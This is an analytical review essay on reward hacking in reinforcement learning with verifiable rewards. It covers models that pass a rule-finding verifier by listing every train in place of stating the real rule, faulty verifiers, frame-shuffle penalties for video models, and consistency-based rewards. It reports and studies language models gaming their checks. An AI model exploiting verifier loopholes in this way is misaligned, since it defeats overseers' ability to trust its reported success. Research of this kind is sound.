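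Helff and colleagues conclude that this behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, because they found no shortcuts in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or other conventional models. This conclusion is the weakest part of their case. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained GPT-5, so they mark its training method as presumed. The Allen Institute for AI publishes how it trains the Olmo models, and two of the three in the table went through RLVR without producing any shortcuts. Olmo-3.1 32B was trained with RLVR for longer than Olmo-3 32B and produced 13 shortcuts, which suggests that more training can bring them out. However, accuracy on the basic tasks also fell from 99% to 81%, so the longer training changed more than the number of shortcuts.

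One of the comparison groups may also be mislabelled. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in the Ministral 3 models, from the French company Mistral, and describe them as reasoning models trained without RLVR. But according to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's own account, the reasoning versions were trained with GRPO on mathematics, code and visual questions, following the RLVR recipe in *Magistral* (2025). Only the "instruct" versions skipped this stage. If Helff and colleagues tested the reasoning versions, as their description suggests, these are three more RLVR models that don't use the shortcut of listing the trains.

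The same research group in Darmstadt has since published more results on a public ranking, AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*. No shortcuts appear in 30 of its 56 entries, some of which are for the same model at different effort levels. Google's Gemini 3 Flash preview solved 80.8% of all tasks with real rules, close to GPT-5's 81.8%, and produced no shortcuts. Neither did the Chinese models GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5. OpenAI's models account for about 97% of the shortcuts on the leaderboard, although GPT-5.4 Mini produced none. RLVR alone therefore doesn't explain the shortcuts, which seem to come from something in the training of particular models.

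On the leaderboard, shortcuts did not always increase with reasoning effort. GPT-5 Mini took 0 shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. But the counts for GPT-5 Nano were 70, 368 and 325, and those for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, were 4, 57 and 11. Longer reasoning may give a model more chance to think of listing the trains, but it also helps the model find the real rule. GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy rose from 44.2% at low effort to 67.5% at high effort.

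### Two runs that differ only in the verifier

Finished models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a version of Olmo-3 7B from before its RLVR stage. Both copies trained on SLR-Bench tasks with Olmo's standard training settings. One copy received its reward from the ordinary verifier and the other from the isomorphic verifier, which requires the answer to work on the renamed task. Each run lasted about 500 steps and took about 48 hours on 64 H100 processors.

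Throughout both runs, the researchers scored the answers with both verifiers. In the run trained with the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept climbing while the isomorphic score levelled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. If every answer scored either 0 or 10, that gap would mean about a third of the answers were shortcuts. In the run trained with the isomorphic verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

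This is much better evidence than the comparison of finished models, because the starting model, tasks and training settings were the same. It also narrows down the cause, since the released Olmo-3 7B had been through RLVR and never listed the trains, but a copy began to do so when trained on these puzzles with a verifier that accepts lists. The 250-step delay makes sense if lists were rare at first, because GRPO can reinforce only what the model already sometimes produces.

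There was only one run of each kind, and such runs can vary a lot. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which a language model judged the answers and the policy could fool it. Training collapsed with five of ten random seeds. A single pair of runs therefore can't show how often the gap would open, or when. The result for the isomorphic verifier needs less support, because that verifier gives no reward for a list of names, so training wouldn't reinforce one. Helff and colleagues point out that they studied one family of tasks and trained a fairly small model.

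### When does training exploit a verifier's mistakes?

The closest independent support comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, in which Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built errors into a verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Olmo-3 7B for 500 steps to add and subtract long decimal numbers, and tracked true accuracy with a correct verifier. With some of the faulty verifiers, which flipped verdicts at random or rejected right answers in a certain format, training was slower but ended at nearly the same accuracy.

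Accepting wrong answers did more harm, and how much depended on what other behavior the error encouraged. One verifier accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly". The models learned to begin with that word and still did most of the sums correctly, but their accuracy levelled off lower than with a correct verifier. Another verifier accepted any response that contained "python". The models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

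To find out why, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. The result depended on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether the responses containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with wrong answers and to a plateau if they went with right ones. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers became rarer still and did no damage, because training also rewarded the model for doing the sums properly.

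The verifier's overall error rate did not reliably predict how much it harmed training. In one test, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, and training reached a plateau. A second version halved this range by accepting errors on only one side of the correct answer. It made fewer mistakes, but the outcome was worse, especially for Olmo, probably because the reward now pushed every answer in the same direction.

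The train experiment looks like one of these plateaus. Listing the trains doesn't undo the model's ability to find rules, but once a list earns full reward, there is little pressure to improve that ability. Egashira and colleagues found that using the correct verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to repair a plateau, whereas preventing a collapse required it on every second step. Even then, the models generally kept the rewarded phrase and combined it with correct reasoning. A list of trains is harder to combine with a real rule, so it isn't clear that occasional isomorphic checks would work as well.

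A weak verifier doesn't always cause trouble. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) made a comparison much like that of Helff and colleagues, using MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. Each exercise originally came with about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. A later project added about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on one set of tests or the other, with five random seeds for each and a preregistered analysis plan.

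After 400 steps, the weak tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new problems, models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the weak tests, and the statistical upper limit on this difference was 0.75 points. The share of the reward going to wrong programs didn't grow during training. Two other small models gave similar results.

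The two experiments' results probably differ because their verifiers accept different kinds of wrong answers. The weak tests miss a different mistake on each exercise. In the largest category of accepted errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. A model can't learn a single habit from such errors, whereas listing the trains works on every puzzle. Li and colleagues found the same contrast in their multiplication experiment, where training almost eliminated the accepted wrong answers when they varied from question to question.

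Models may not learn to use a loophole even when it works on many problems. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of deliberately flawed verifier. The problem descriptions contained hints that made the flaws discoverable. EleutherAI tried many ways of training Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems, but the models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the tests had missed.

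Some model families seem to learn shortcuts more easily than others. After EleutherAI trained models on written examples of exploits, GPT-OSS 20B exploited new kinds of flaw in about 25% of cases without being asked, while Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which models could cheat by overwriting the tests. Only two of the eight models learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so there is little evidence about most other families.

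### Shuffled videos

The altered copy in the train experiment has a known correct answer, but *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) used an alteration whose effect is much less certain. The study trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which accepts video and text, to answer questions about video clips. The reward was 0.9 for a right answer plus 0.1 for putting the answer in the required tag.

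Xu tested saved copies of the model on 640 separate five-option multiple-choice questions about the order or progress of events. The model answered each question once with the video frames in order and once with them shuffled, and Xu measured the share of answers that stayed the same. Shuffling destroys the order of events, so Xu takes an unchanged answer as a sign that the model isn't really using the video.

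For roughly the first 16 steps of training, between 75% and 78% of answers stayed the same. The share then rose sharply to around 91% by about step 24 and remained there. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve and levelled off at 90%. The jump is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run, although both runs used the same model and the same kind of data.

### What does an unchanged answer mean?

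Before the jump, three quarters of the model's answers already stayed the same when the frames were shuffled, although Xu describes the model at that stage as genuinely sensitive to the shuffling. Xu compares the results with a chance level of 20%, the score of a model that guessed at random among the five options whenever the frames were shuffled. A model that ignored the video would score 100%, because Xu always used the model's most probable answer, which would be the same both times. The starting level was much closer to 100% than to 20%, so training strengthened a tendency that the model already had.

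Keeping the same answer may also be reasonable, because many questions about videos don't depend on the order of the frames. *What Happens When* (2025) tested two versions of the video model LLaVA-OneVision on nine benchmarks, and both kept more than 82% of their original accuracy when the frames were shuffled. Xu's questions come from NExT-QA, a dataset on which a model can do reasonably well with a single frame chosen at random, according to *Perceive, Query & Reason* (2024).

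Choosing questions about the order of events reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a question asks what a man does after picking up a ball, and throwing it is the only option that appears in the clip, a model can answer correctly from shuffled frames. Xu selected questions by what they asked about. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) applies a stricter test, counting a question as temporal only if GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro answers it correctly with the frames in order and fails when they are shuffled.

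Timestamps, which Xu doesn't discuss, could matter too. If each frame keeps its timestamp when the frames are shuffled, a model could work out the original order and rightly give the same answer. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) examines models that receive a timestamp before each frame, and varies the timestamps separately from the order of the frames.

The jump might even mean that the model's answers had become more stable in general. One could check this with a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as slightly cropping every frame. If unchanged answers became equally common after cropping, the jump would have little to do with the order of events. Xu's diagnostic has no such control. So the results are compatible with a growing shortcut, but they don't show that the model stopped using the video. A shuffled clip still contains every frame, and a model that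 used all of them could give the same answer before and after shuffling.

### A penalty that can reward mistakes

Xu then tried to suppress the shortcut with a penalty. The full reward was

$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h.$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is right, $f$ is 1 if it is in the required tag, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is right and the model gives the same answer to the shuffled clip. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Xu compared strengths of 0, 1 and 2. As the strength increased, the model less often gave the same answer to the shuffled and unshuffled clips, but it also answered fewer of the unshuffled clips correctly.

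| Penalty strength | Unchanged answers | Accuracy | Right and unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Xu argues that the shortcut had inflated the model's accuracy and that the penalty removed the inflated part. As evidence, Xu notes that accuracy fell by 0.27, less than the 0.43 share of unchanged answers. But the formula suggests another explanation. The rewards for answers in the required tag are as follows.

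| Answer to the ordinary clip | Answer to the shuffled clip | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Different | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | The same | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Any | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At strength 1, a right answer that stays right when the frames are shuffled earns less reward than a wrong one. At strength 2, the difference is much larger. Suppose the question is what colour a dog is. The dog is the same colour in every frame, so a model that watches carefully will answer correctly for both the original and the shuffled video. At strength 1 it would receive 0 for this, but 0.1 for getting the colour wrong.

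Standard GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so even a difference of 0.1 can produce large advantages. If three of four rollouts correctly answer "brown" but would give the same answer for the shuffled clip, and the fourth is wrong, the right answers each earn 0 and the wrong one earns 0.1. The wrong answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each right answer has −0.58, the same as if the wrong answer had earned 1.

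The effect depends on how likely the model is to repeat its right answer for the shuffled clip. If this probability is $q$, a right answer earns $1-\lambda q$ on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. Being right therefore pays only if

$$q < \frac{0.9}{\lambda}.$$

The limit is 90% at strength 1 and 45% at strength 2. A competent model will exceed both on any question that doesn't depend on the order of the frames. With a penalty strength below 0.9, a right answer would always earn more than a wrong one, but Xu didn't test any strength between 0 and 1.

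Based on the reported averages, at strength 2 the trained model's answers to the test questions would earn an average reward of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.55 - 2 \times 0.38$, or about −0.17, assuming they all used the required tag. A model that got every question wrong would earn more, at 0.1.

In Xu's figures, 82% of the unpenalized model's answers were right and 78% were both right and unchanged, so only 4% were right and changed. The same subtraction gives the other groups.

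| Penalty strength | Right, changed | Wrong, unchanged | Wrong, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

As the penalty strength increased from 0 to 2, the share of answers that changed with the shuffling rose by 43 percentage points. Answers that were right for the ordinary clip account for only 13 of these points, and wrong answers for the other 30. If the penalty had mainly taught the model to follow the order of events, we would expect most of the increase to come from right answers.

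Some loss of accuracy would also fit Xu's account. A model that stops using a shortcut before it has learned to follow events will make mistakes, and its guesses may change from one version of the clip to the other. The experiment can't distinguish this effect from that of rewarding wrong answers. A better test would apply the penalty only to questions that depend on the order of the frames, or reward the model for changing its answer correctly, as Du and colleagues do.

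### Does it matter when the penalty starts?

Xu also asked whether a shortcut is harder to remove once it has formed. Xu took three copies of the model from the run without a penalty, one each from before, during and well after the jump, and trained each for 50 more steps with a penalty of strength 1. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% for the early copy, ended at about 74% to 78% for the middle copy, and stayed between about 78% and 88% for the late one. Xu concludes that the penalty works best in a critical window before and around the jump.

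Part of this difference was there from the start, because the late copy began at about 91% and the early one at 75% to 78%. Each starting point also had only one run.

Another of Xu's runs fits the idea of a critical window poorly. In the main run at strength 1, the penalty applied from the first step, well before the jump usually happens, but the share of unchanged answers still rose to about 89% before falling to 67%. That run lasted 150 steps, three times as long as the late copy's extra training, so the late copy may have needed more time.

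Xu does not report accuracy for the three timing runs. With this reward, unchanged answers can become rarer either because the model has started to follow the order of events or because it is making more mistakes. To tell whether an early penalty is better, one would have to train the late copy longer and compare the copies' accuracy with the frames in order.

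## Which changes to an input should change the answer?

Xu's penalty was based on the assumption that shuffling a video's frames should change the answer, which is false for a question about the colour of a dog. Every consistency check depends on a claim about how an edit affects the correct answer. If the claim is false, a policy that always answers correctly fails the check, and training pushes it towards a mistake. Even a true claim can be nearly useless if policies that ignore the evidence also pass the check.

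Whether an edit should change the answer depends on the question as well as the edit. Mirroring a photograph, for example, doesn't change the answer to "Is the boy taller than the cat?" Someone therefore has to identify which questions the edit affects before applying it, a step that Du and colleagues automate for video.

### Five policies and three edits

A set of photographs shows a boy and a cat, with the boy on the left in half of them. Half the questions name the boy first ("Is the boy left of the cat?") and half name the cat first ("Is the cat left of the boy?"). The table shows how five policies respond to cropping, mirroring and swapping the names. The name-order policy answers yes whenever the question names the boy first. The reversed policy uses the photograph but gives the opposite of the right answer.

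| Policy | Cropping (answer should stay) | Mirroring (answer should flip) | Swapping names (answer should flip) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the photograph | Passes | Passes | Passes | 100% |
| Always says yes | Passes | Fails | Fails | 50% |
| Goes by name order | Passes | Fails | Passes | 50% |
| Guesses | Passes half the time | Passes half the time | Passes half the time | 50% |
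| Reversed | Passes | Passes | Passes | 0% |

Unless a policy answers at random, its answer changes only if the edit alters something it uses. The policy that always says yes ignores its input, so adding more kinds of crop will never reveal this.

The name-order policy uses only the question. Cropping or mirroring the photograph doesn't change the question, so the policy gives the same answer, which is right for the crop but wrong for the mirror image. Swapping the names correctly reverses its answer, so it passes that test without using the photograph. A policy that checks whether the boy is on the left but ignores the wording passes the mirror test and fails the name swap. The name swap exposes some policies that ignore the photograph, such as always saying yes, but only an edit that changes the photograph can expose them all.

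Combining edits can make a test weaker. Mirroring the photograph and swapping the names each reverse the correct answer, so doing both leaves it unchanged, and the policy that always says yes passes again. Uscidda and colleagues illustrate their method by mirroring the image, swapping the objects and replacing "left" with "right" all at once. Together, these three edits reverse the correct answer, so always saying yes fails. The name-order policy passes, however, because the swap reverses its answer and the other two edits don't affect it.

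None of these edits can expose the reversed policy. Each question has four versions: the original, the mirrored one, the one with swapped names, and the one with both changes. Only two of the 16 possible patterns of yes and no satisfy both relations, one with all four answers right and one with all four wrong. A policy that guesses at random produces one of these two patterns an eighth of the time. A single known answer tells the two apart, but only for that photograph, because a policy could be right about every version of the indoor scenes and wrong about every version of the outdoor ones.

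### Metamorphic relations

Software engineers faced the same problem with programs whose output is hard to check. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. It is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest, but a tester can swap the start and end and run the program again. If every link works in both directions, the distance should be the same, although the path may differ. With one-way streets, a correct program could fail the test.

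The expected answer can also change in a known way. In another example from Chen, Cheung and Yiu, a faulty search program correctly finds the number 25 at position 6 of the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Its neighbours, 18 and 40, should then be at positions 5 and 7, and searching for either one reveals the fault. They warn that passing such checks doesn't prove a program correct, and the reversed policy is an extreme case.

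Testers call these rules metamorphic relations. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write one as an implication,

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)),$$

where $f$ is the system under test. If the inputs stand in the relation $\mathcal{R}_i$, the outputs should stand in the relation $\mathcal{R}_o$. The map $\phi_T$ is a special case with two inputs, one a transformed copy of the other. The general form also covers weaker claims, for example that the second answer should differ from the first, and relations among three or more inputs.

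Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations for language tasks from 44 papers. Most require equivalent answers, and the next largest group requires different ones. The same edit can belong to either group, depending on the task. Changing the tense of a text should not change its sentiment, but the catalogue also lists a change of tense as an edit that should change the answer to a question. That is doubtful as a general rule, since the answer to both "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Was Paris the capital of France?" is yes.

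The team then ran about 560,000 tests with 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests. The researchers checked 937 of these violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a later account of the same work, attributes the false alarms to the ambiguity of language and describes them as hard to avoid.

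A false alarm wastes some of a tester's time, but in training it changes the model. If that sample is typical, roughly 7% of all tests would have wrongly penalized the model. The models are now old, and a better one might make fewer real mistakes. The faulty relations would still be faulty, so false alarms would then make up a larger share of what the check detects.

### Counterfactual invariance

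In machine learning, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave a formal definition of the case where the answer should stay the same. Let $Z$ be an attribute that should not matter, such as the genre of a film under review, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if the attribute had the value $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

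$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

Pairs of texts that differ only in $Z$ would test this condition directly, but such pairs are often unavailable. Veitch and colleagues therefore asked how an invariant predictor would behave on ordinary data, where each review exists in only one version. Its outputs must be statistically independent of $Z$, but the kind of independence depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. A regularizer, a penalty added to the training objective, can enforce either kind, but enforcing the wrong one penalizes a good model. Two invented examples show why.

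In the first, the label causes the text, because reviewers form an opinion and then write it down. Suppose 80% of comedy reviews are positive but only 40% of horror reviews are. A perfect sentiment classifier will label reviews positive at those same rates, so a regularizer that requires equal rates overall would force it to make mistakes. The right regularizer compares the genres separately among positive reviews and among negative reviews, because within each group a perfect classifier gives the same answer for both genres.

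In the second example, the text causes the label, because readers vote on whether a review is helpful. Suppose half the reviews in each genre are thorough. Comedy fans vote for every thorough review and half of the others, while horror fans vote only for thorough ones. A classifier that detects thoroughness and ignores genre will select half the reviews in each genre, so the overall comparison is right. Among helpful reviews, it will select two thirds of the comedy reviews and all of the horror reviews. The separate comparison, which was correct in the first example, would wrongly penalize the classifier for this difference.

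Passing even the right independence test is weak evidence that a predictor would keep its answer if $Z$ changed. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that no set of independence conditions bounds how often the answer would change. A classifier might say "positive" for half the reviews in each genre, so that the overall rates look perfect, and still reverse its answer on every review if someone changed the genre. This is a strong argument for constructing the second input where possible, as mirroring does, because the pair shows whether an individual answer changes.

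Fawkes and Evans also found that exact invariance can be very restrictive. In almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that use nothing that $Z$ affects. If $Z$ affects everything in the input, only constant functions remain, such as the policy that always outputs yes.

### Invariant risk minimization

Both methods so far require someone to specify which attribute shouldn't matter. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) tried to identify it from the data. The paper's example is a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background, because most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand. If the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one but 90% in the other, the link between cows and grass is unstable, while the shape of a cow is the same in both.

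The method looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that one classifier $w$ is the best possible in every environment $e$:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{for all } e.$$

Here $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. A representation that includes the background violates the constraint, because the best weight for grass differs between the countries. The exact problem is hard to solve, so in practice the method adds a penalty that is zero when a fixed classifier is optimal in each environment.

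Arjovsky and colleagues tested their method, invariant risk minimization, on handwritten digits coloured red or green. Shape predicted the label 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. Ordinary training relied on colour, so it reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments but only 17.1% on the test. Invariant risk minimization reached 70.8% on the training environments and 66.9% on the test.

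Later work showed how much this success depends on the setting. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that in a linear model the method needs more environments than there are unstable features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses only unstable features can achieve a lower training error than the one the method is meant to find. Few datasets have enough environments for photographs, which may have thousands of such features. For nonlinear models, they constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies the objective on the training data but gets almost every answer wrong once the unstable correlations reverse.

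Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a fault in the practical version of invariant risk minimization. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and made shape the more reliable. When the colour correlation reversed, the test loss was 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version. Adding more training environments does not necessarily fix the fault.

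Invariant risk minimization has also given disappointing results on realistic images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the method's four inventors, found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best specialized methods across seven datasets. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) later reported average accuracies on five datasets of 62.0% for ordinary training and 60.1% for invariant risk minimization. DomainNet alone accounts for the difference. On the other four datasets, the averages are nearly equal, at 69.2% for ordinary training and 69.5% for invariant risk minimization.

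Most of these objections concern inferring which features are stable from datasets that happen to differ. Counterfactual pairs avoid that step because the designer already knows what the edit does. But a set of edits cannot expose a cue that it never separates from the right answer, just as data from two countries cannot expose a cue that is equally common in both. This is why the name swap fails to catch the name-order policy.

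### Edits certified by a solver

Geometry determines the effect of mirroring a photograph. *NormWorlds-CF* (Xinqi Zhang, 2026) achieves similar certainty for rules and exceptions by building small artificial legal systems and using a program to work out the verdicts. In one example, Alice is an apprentice who wants to enter an archive during an emergency rescue. One rule forbids apprentices to enter, another permits entry for a rescue, and the second has priority. The program returns "permitted", then solves edited versions of the example.

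| Type of edit | Example | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Reorder the facts and rules | Permitted |
| Distractor | Add an irrelevant fact | Permitted |
| Support | Remove the emergency | Forbidden |
| Priority | Remove the priority between the rules | Conflict unresolved |

The dataset pairs each of 270 original cases with four edited versions, for a total of 1,080 pairs. The model sees both cases in a pair and writes a short record of how they differ. The record gives the type of edit and lists changes to the verdict, the facts and rules that support it, the set of arguments that succeed, and the attacks between arguments. The solver supplies the correct record, so no language model has to judge the output.

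Xinqi Zhang compared three rewards for GRPO. The answer-only reward checks whether the model correctly reports what happens to the verdict, plus some formatting. The sparse reward asks for an exactly correct record. The third, called MR-GRPO after metamorphic relations, gives partial credit that depends on the type of edit. Its central term is

$$A_{\text{class}} = \begin{cases} \eta^{I}_{\text{fam}} A_{\text{fam}} + \eta_{\text{same}} A_{\text{same}} + \sum \eta E & \text{surface and distractor edits,} \\ \eta^{C}_{\text{fam}} A_{\text{fam}} + \eta_{\text{chg}} A_{\text{chg}} + \eta_{\text{prs}} A_{\text{prs}} & \text{support and priority edits.} \end{cases}$$

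The $\eta$ values are fixed weights. $A_{\text{fam}}$ rewards the model for recognizing whether the edit matters. If the edit doesn't matter, $A_{\text{same}}$ rewards an unchanged verdict and the $E$ terms reward empty lists of changes. If it does matter, $A_{\text{chg}}$ rewards a changed verdict and $A_{\text{prs}}$ rewards listing changes where they exist. Other terms reward identifying the exact type of edit and getting the details right, and penalize confusing an edit that matters with one that doesn't.

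Suppose the model correctly reports that reordering the rules does not change the verdict, but mislabels the reordering as a support edit. The answer-only reward gives full credit for the verdict, the sparse reward scores the record as wrong, and MR-GRPO gives partial credit.

Each run in the main comparison trained Qwen3-4B for 40 steps from the same starting point, with three random seeds per reward. These are the average accuracies on 240 new pairs, in percent.

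| What the model got right | Sparse | Answer-only | MR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the edit matters | 79.0 | 70.3 | 78.1 |
| Exact type of edit | 60.8 | 54.0 | 59.4 |
| Change in the verdict | 61.0 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| Change in the supporting facts and rules | 56.2 | 59.7 | 62.1 |
| All listed changes | 43.1 | 43.5 | 44.3 |

Answer-only training improved the verdict, which was the field it rewarded, but the model began to label harmless edits as changes. MR-GRPO did as well on the verdict while avoiding most of this mislabeling, and it beat answer-only reward on both measures of edit type with every seed. Its advantage over the sparse reward is narrower, because models trained with the sparse reward remained slightly better at recognizing edits. Complete lists of changes hardly improved under any reward. Part of the explanation is that all the rewards within a group were identical in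 44% of the groups in the sparse runs, compared with 32% for answer-only and 11% for MR-GRPO, and such groups provide no training signal.

In one run per reward on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, MR-GRPO raised accuracy at identifying the type of edit from 24.2% with the sparse reward to 33.8%. Naming the same type every time would score 25%. The model trained with MR-GRPO identified 48 of 60 priority edits and 33 of 60 support edits, but none of the 120 surface and distractor edits. On kinds of case that were absent from training, accuracy was only 25.8% with both rewards.

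This task also differs from a counterfactual consistency check, in which the model judges each case separately and the verdicts are then compared. Here, the model sees both cases side by side and describes the difference. A model could learn to recognize a priority edit and still give the wrong verdict when it sees only the edited case. Xinqi Zhang doesn't test whether the training made separate verdicts more consistent. Another limit is that the solver can certify an edit only if someone has already written the rules in its formal language.

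### Excessive invariance

A model is excessively invariant if it ignores a change that should alter its answer. The simplest example is a policy that always says yes, and a consistency reward can produce it. Suppose a share $m$ of the training pairs should have different answers, and the reward checks only whether the model's two answers match or differ as they should. A policy that always gives the same answer passes $1-m$ of the pairs, and one that guesses yes or no at random passes half. If every edit is a crop, $m$ is zero and the constant policy earns full reward. It loses its advantage over guessing when half the edits should change the answer.

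Adding a reward for accuracy helps only somewhat. If three quarters of the correct answers are yes, a policy that always answers yes gets both members of a cropped pair right 75% of the time. It never gets both members of a mirrored pair right, because one of the two correct answers is always no.

The same fault appears in methods that penalize dependence on an attribute. Veitch and colleagues found that too strong a penalty makes the model give every input the same answer. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly note that a predictor that uses no features is perfectly stable across environments but predicts poorly. Both methods need the ordinary error term to keep the model from ignoring its input.

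Language models seem to show some excessive invariance even without such training. Cho and colleagues asked their three models to name the relation between two people or things in a text, then swapped the two and asked again. When the relation was symmetrical, such as "is married to", the answer should have stayed the same, and the models failed 6% of the time. They failed 80% of the time when the relation was asymmetrical, such as "is the mother of", and the answer should have changed to the inverse. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because a model can pass the symmetrical test by repeating a wrong answer but has to find the inverse relation to pass the asymmetrical one. Still, testing only symmetrical relations would have made the models look nearly faultless.

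Designers therefore need to decide for each pair of inputs whether the difference should change the answer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompts that differ in race or gender. Using only edits that should change the answer would create the opposite problem. If mirrored photographs contain backwards lettering, a policy could learn to answer correctly for the original photograph and give the opposite answer whenever it notices the lettering. It would pass every test in which mirroring should change the answer, but it would also reverse its answer to "Is the boy taller than the cat?", which mirroring should not change.

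## How is the consistency condition built into the reward?

One way to try to build the consistency condition into GRPO is to run the model on an altered copy of each input and add a bonus to the reward when the two sets of answers compare well. But GRPO often removes this bonus when it normalizes the rewards. Du and colleagues found this problem in earlier video methods. Their alternative, Counterfactual Relational Policy Optimization (CRPO), also trains the model directly on its answers to the altered copy.

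### How a bonus cancels

Suppose six of eight rollouts are right and earn a reward of 1 each. A right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73, as in the earlier examples with three quarters of the answers right. Suppose the model also did better on the original video than on a shuffled copy, so the trainer raises the reward for each right answer to 1.3. The mean becomes 0.975 and the standard deviation 0.563. A right answer's advantage is (1.3 − 0.975)/0.563, which is still +0.58, and a wrong answer's is still −1.73.

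In general, let $c_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, with mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A bonus of $C$ for every right answer multiplies all the rewards by $1+C$, and the factor cancels:

$$A_i = \frac{(1+C)c_i - (1+C)\bar c}{(1+C)\sigma_c} = \frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_c}.$$

This holds only if the factor is positive. A penalty that gives right answers a lower reward than wrong ones, as Xu's frame-shuffling penalty could, reverses the advantages.

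If every rollout gets the same bonus, right or wrong, the bonus disappears even earlier, when GRPO subtracts the mean. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved this in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, as part of a general theory of rewards that depend on the other rollouts in a group.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would preserve the bonus for right answers as a 30% larger update on that question. But the larger update would still reinforce every right answer equally, including one that the model reached without following the video. Even without the cancellation, a bonus that depends on the group's overall performance can't specifically reward the rollouts that used the evidence.

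### T-GRPO and ArrowRL

*Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) introduced T-GRPO, which adds this kind of bonus. For each question, the model answers eight times with the video frames in order and four times with them shuffled. If the share of right answers is at least as high with ordered frames as with shuffled ones, every right answer to the ordered video earns an extra 0.3. Ties count, so a model that ignores frame order will often earn the bonus too.

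The cancellation is not quite exact in the original version, because Feng and colleagues also gave an extra 0.2 to right answers of moderate length. The temporal bonus makes this length bonus a smaller part of the total reward, which changes the advantages slightly, but in a way unrelated to the order of events.

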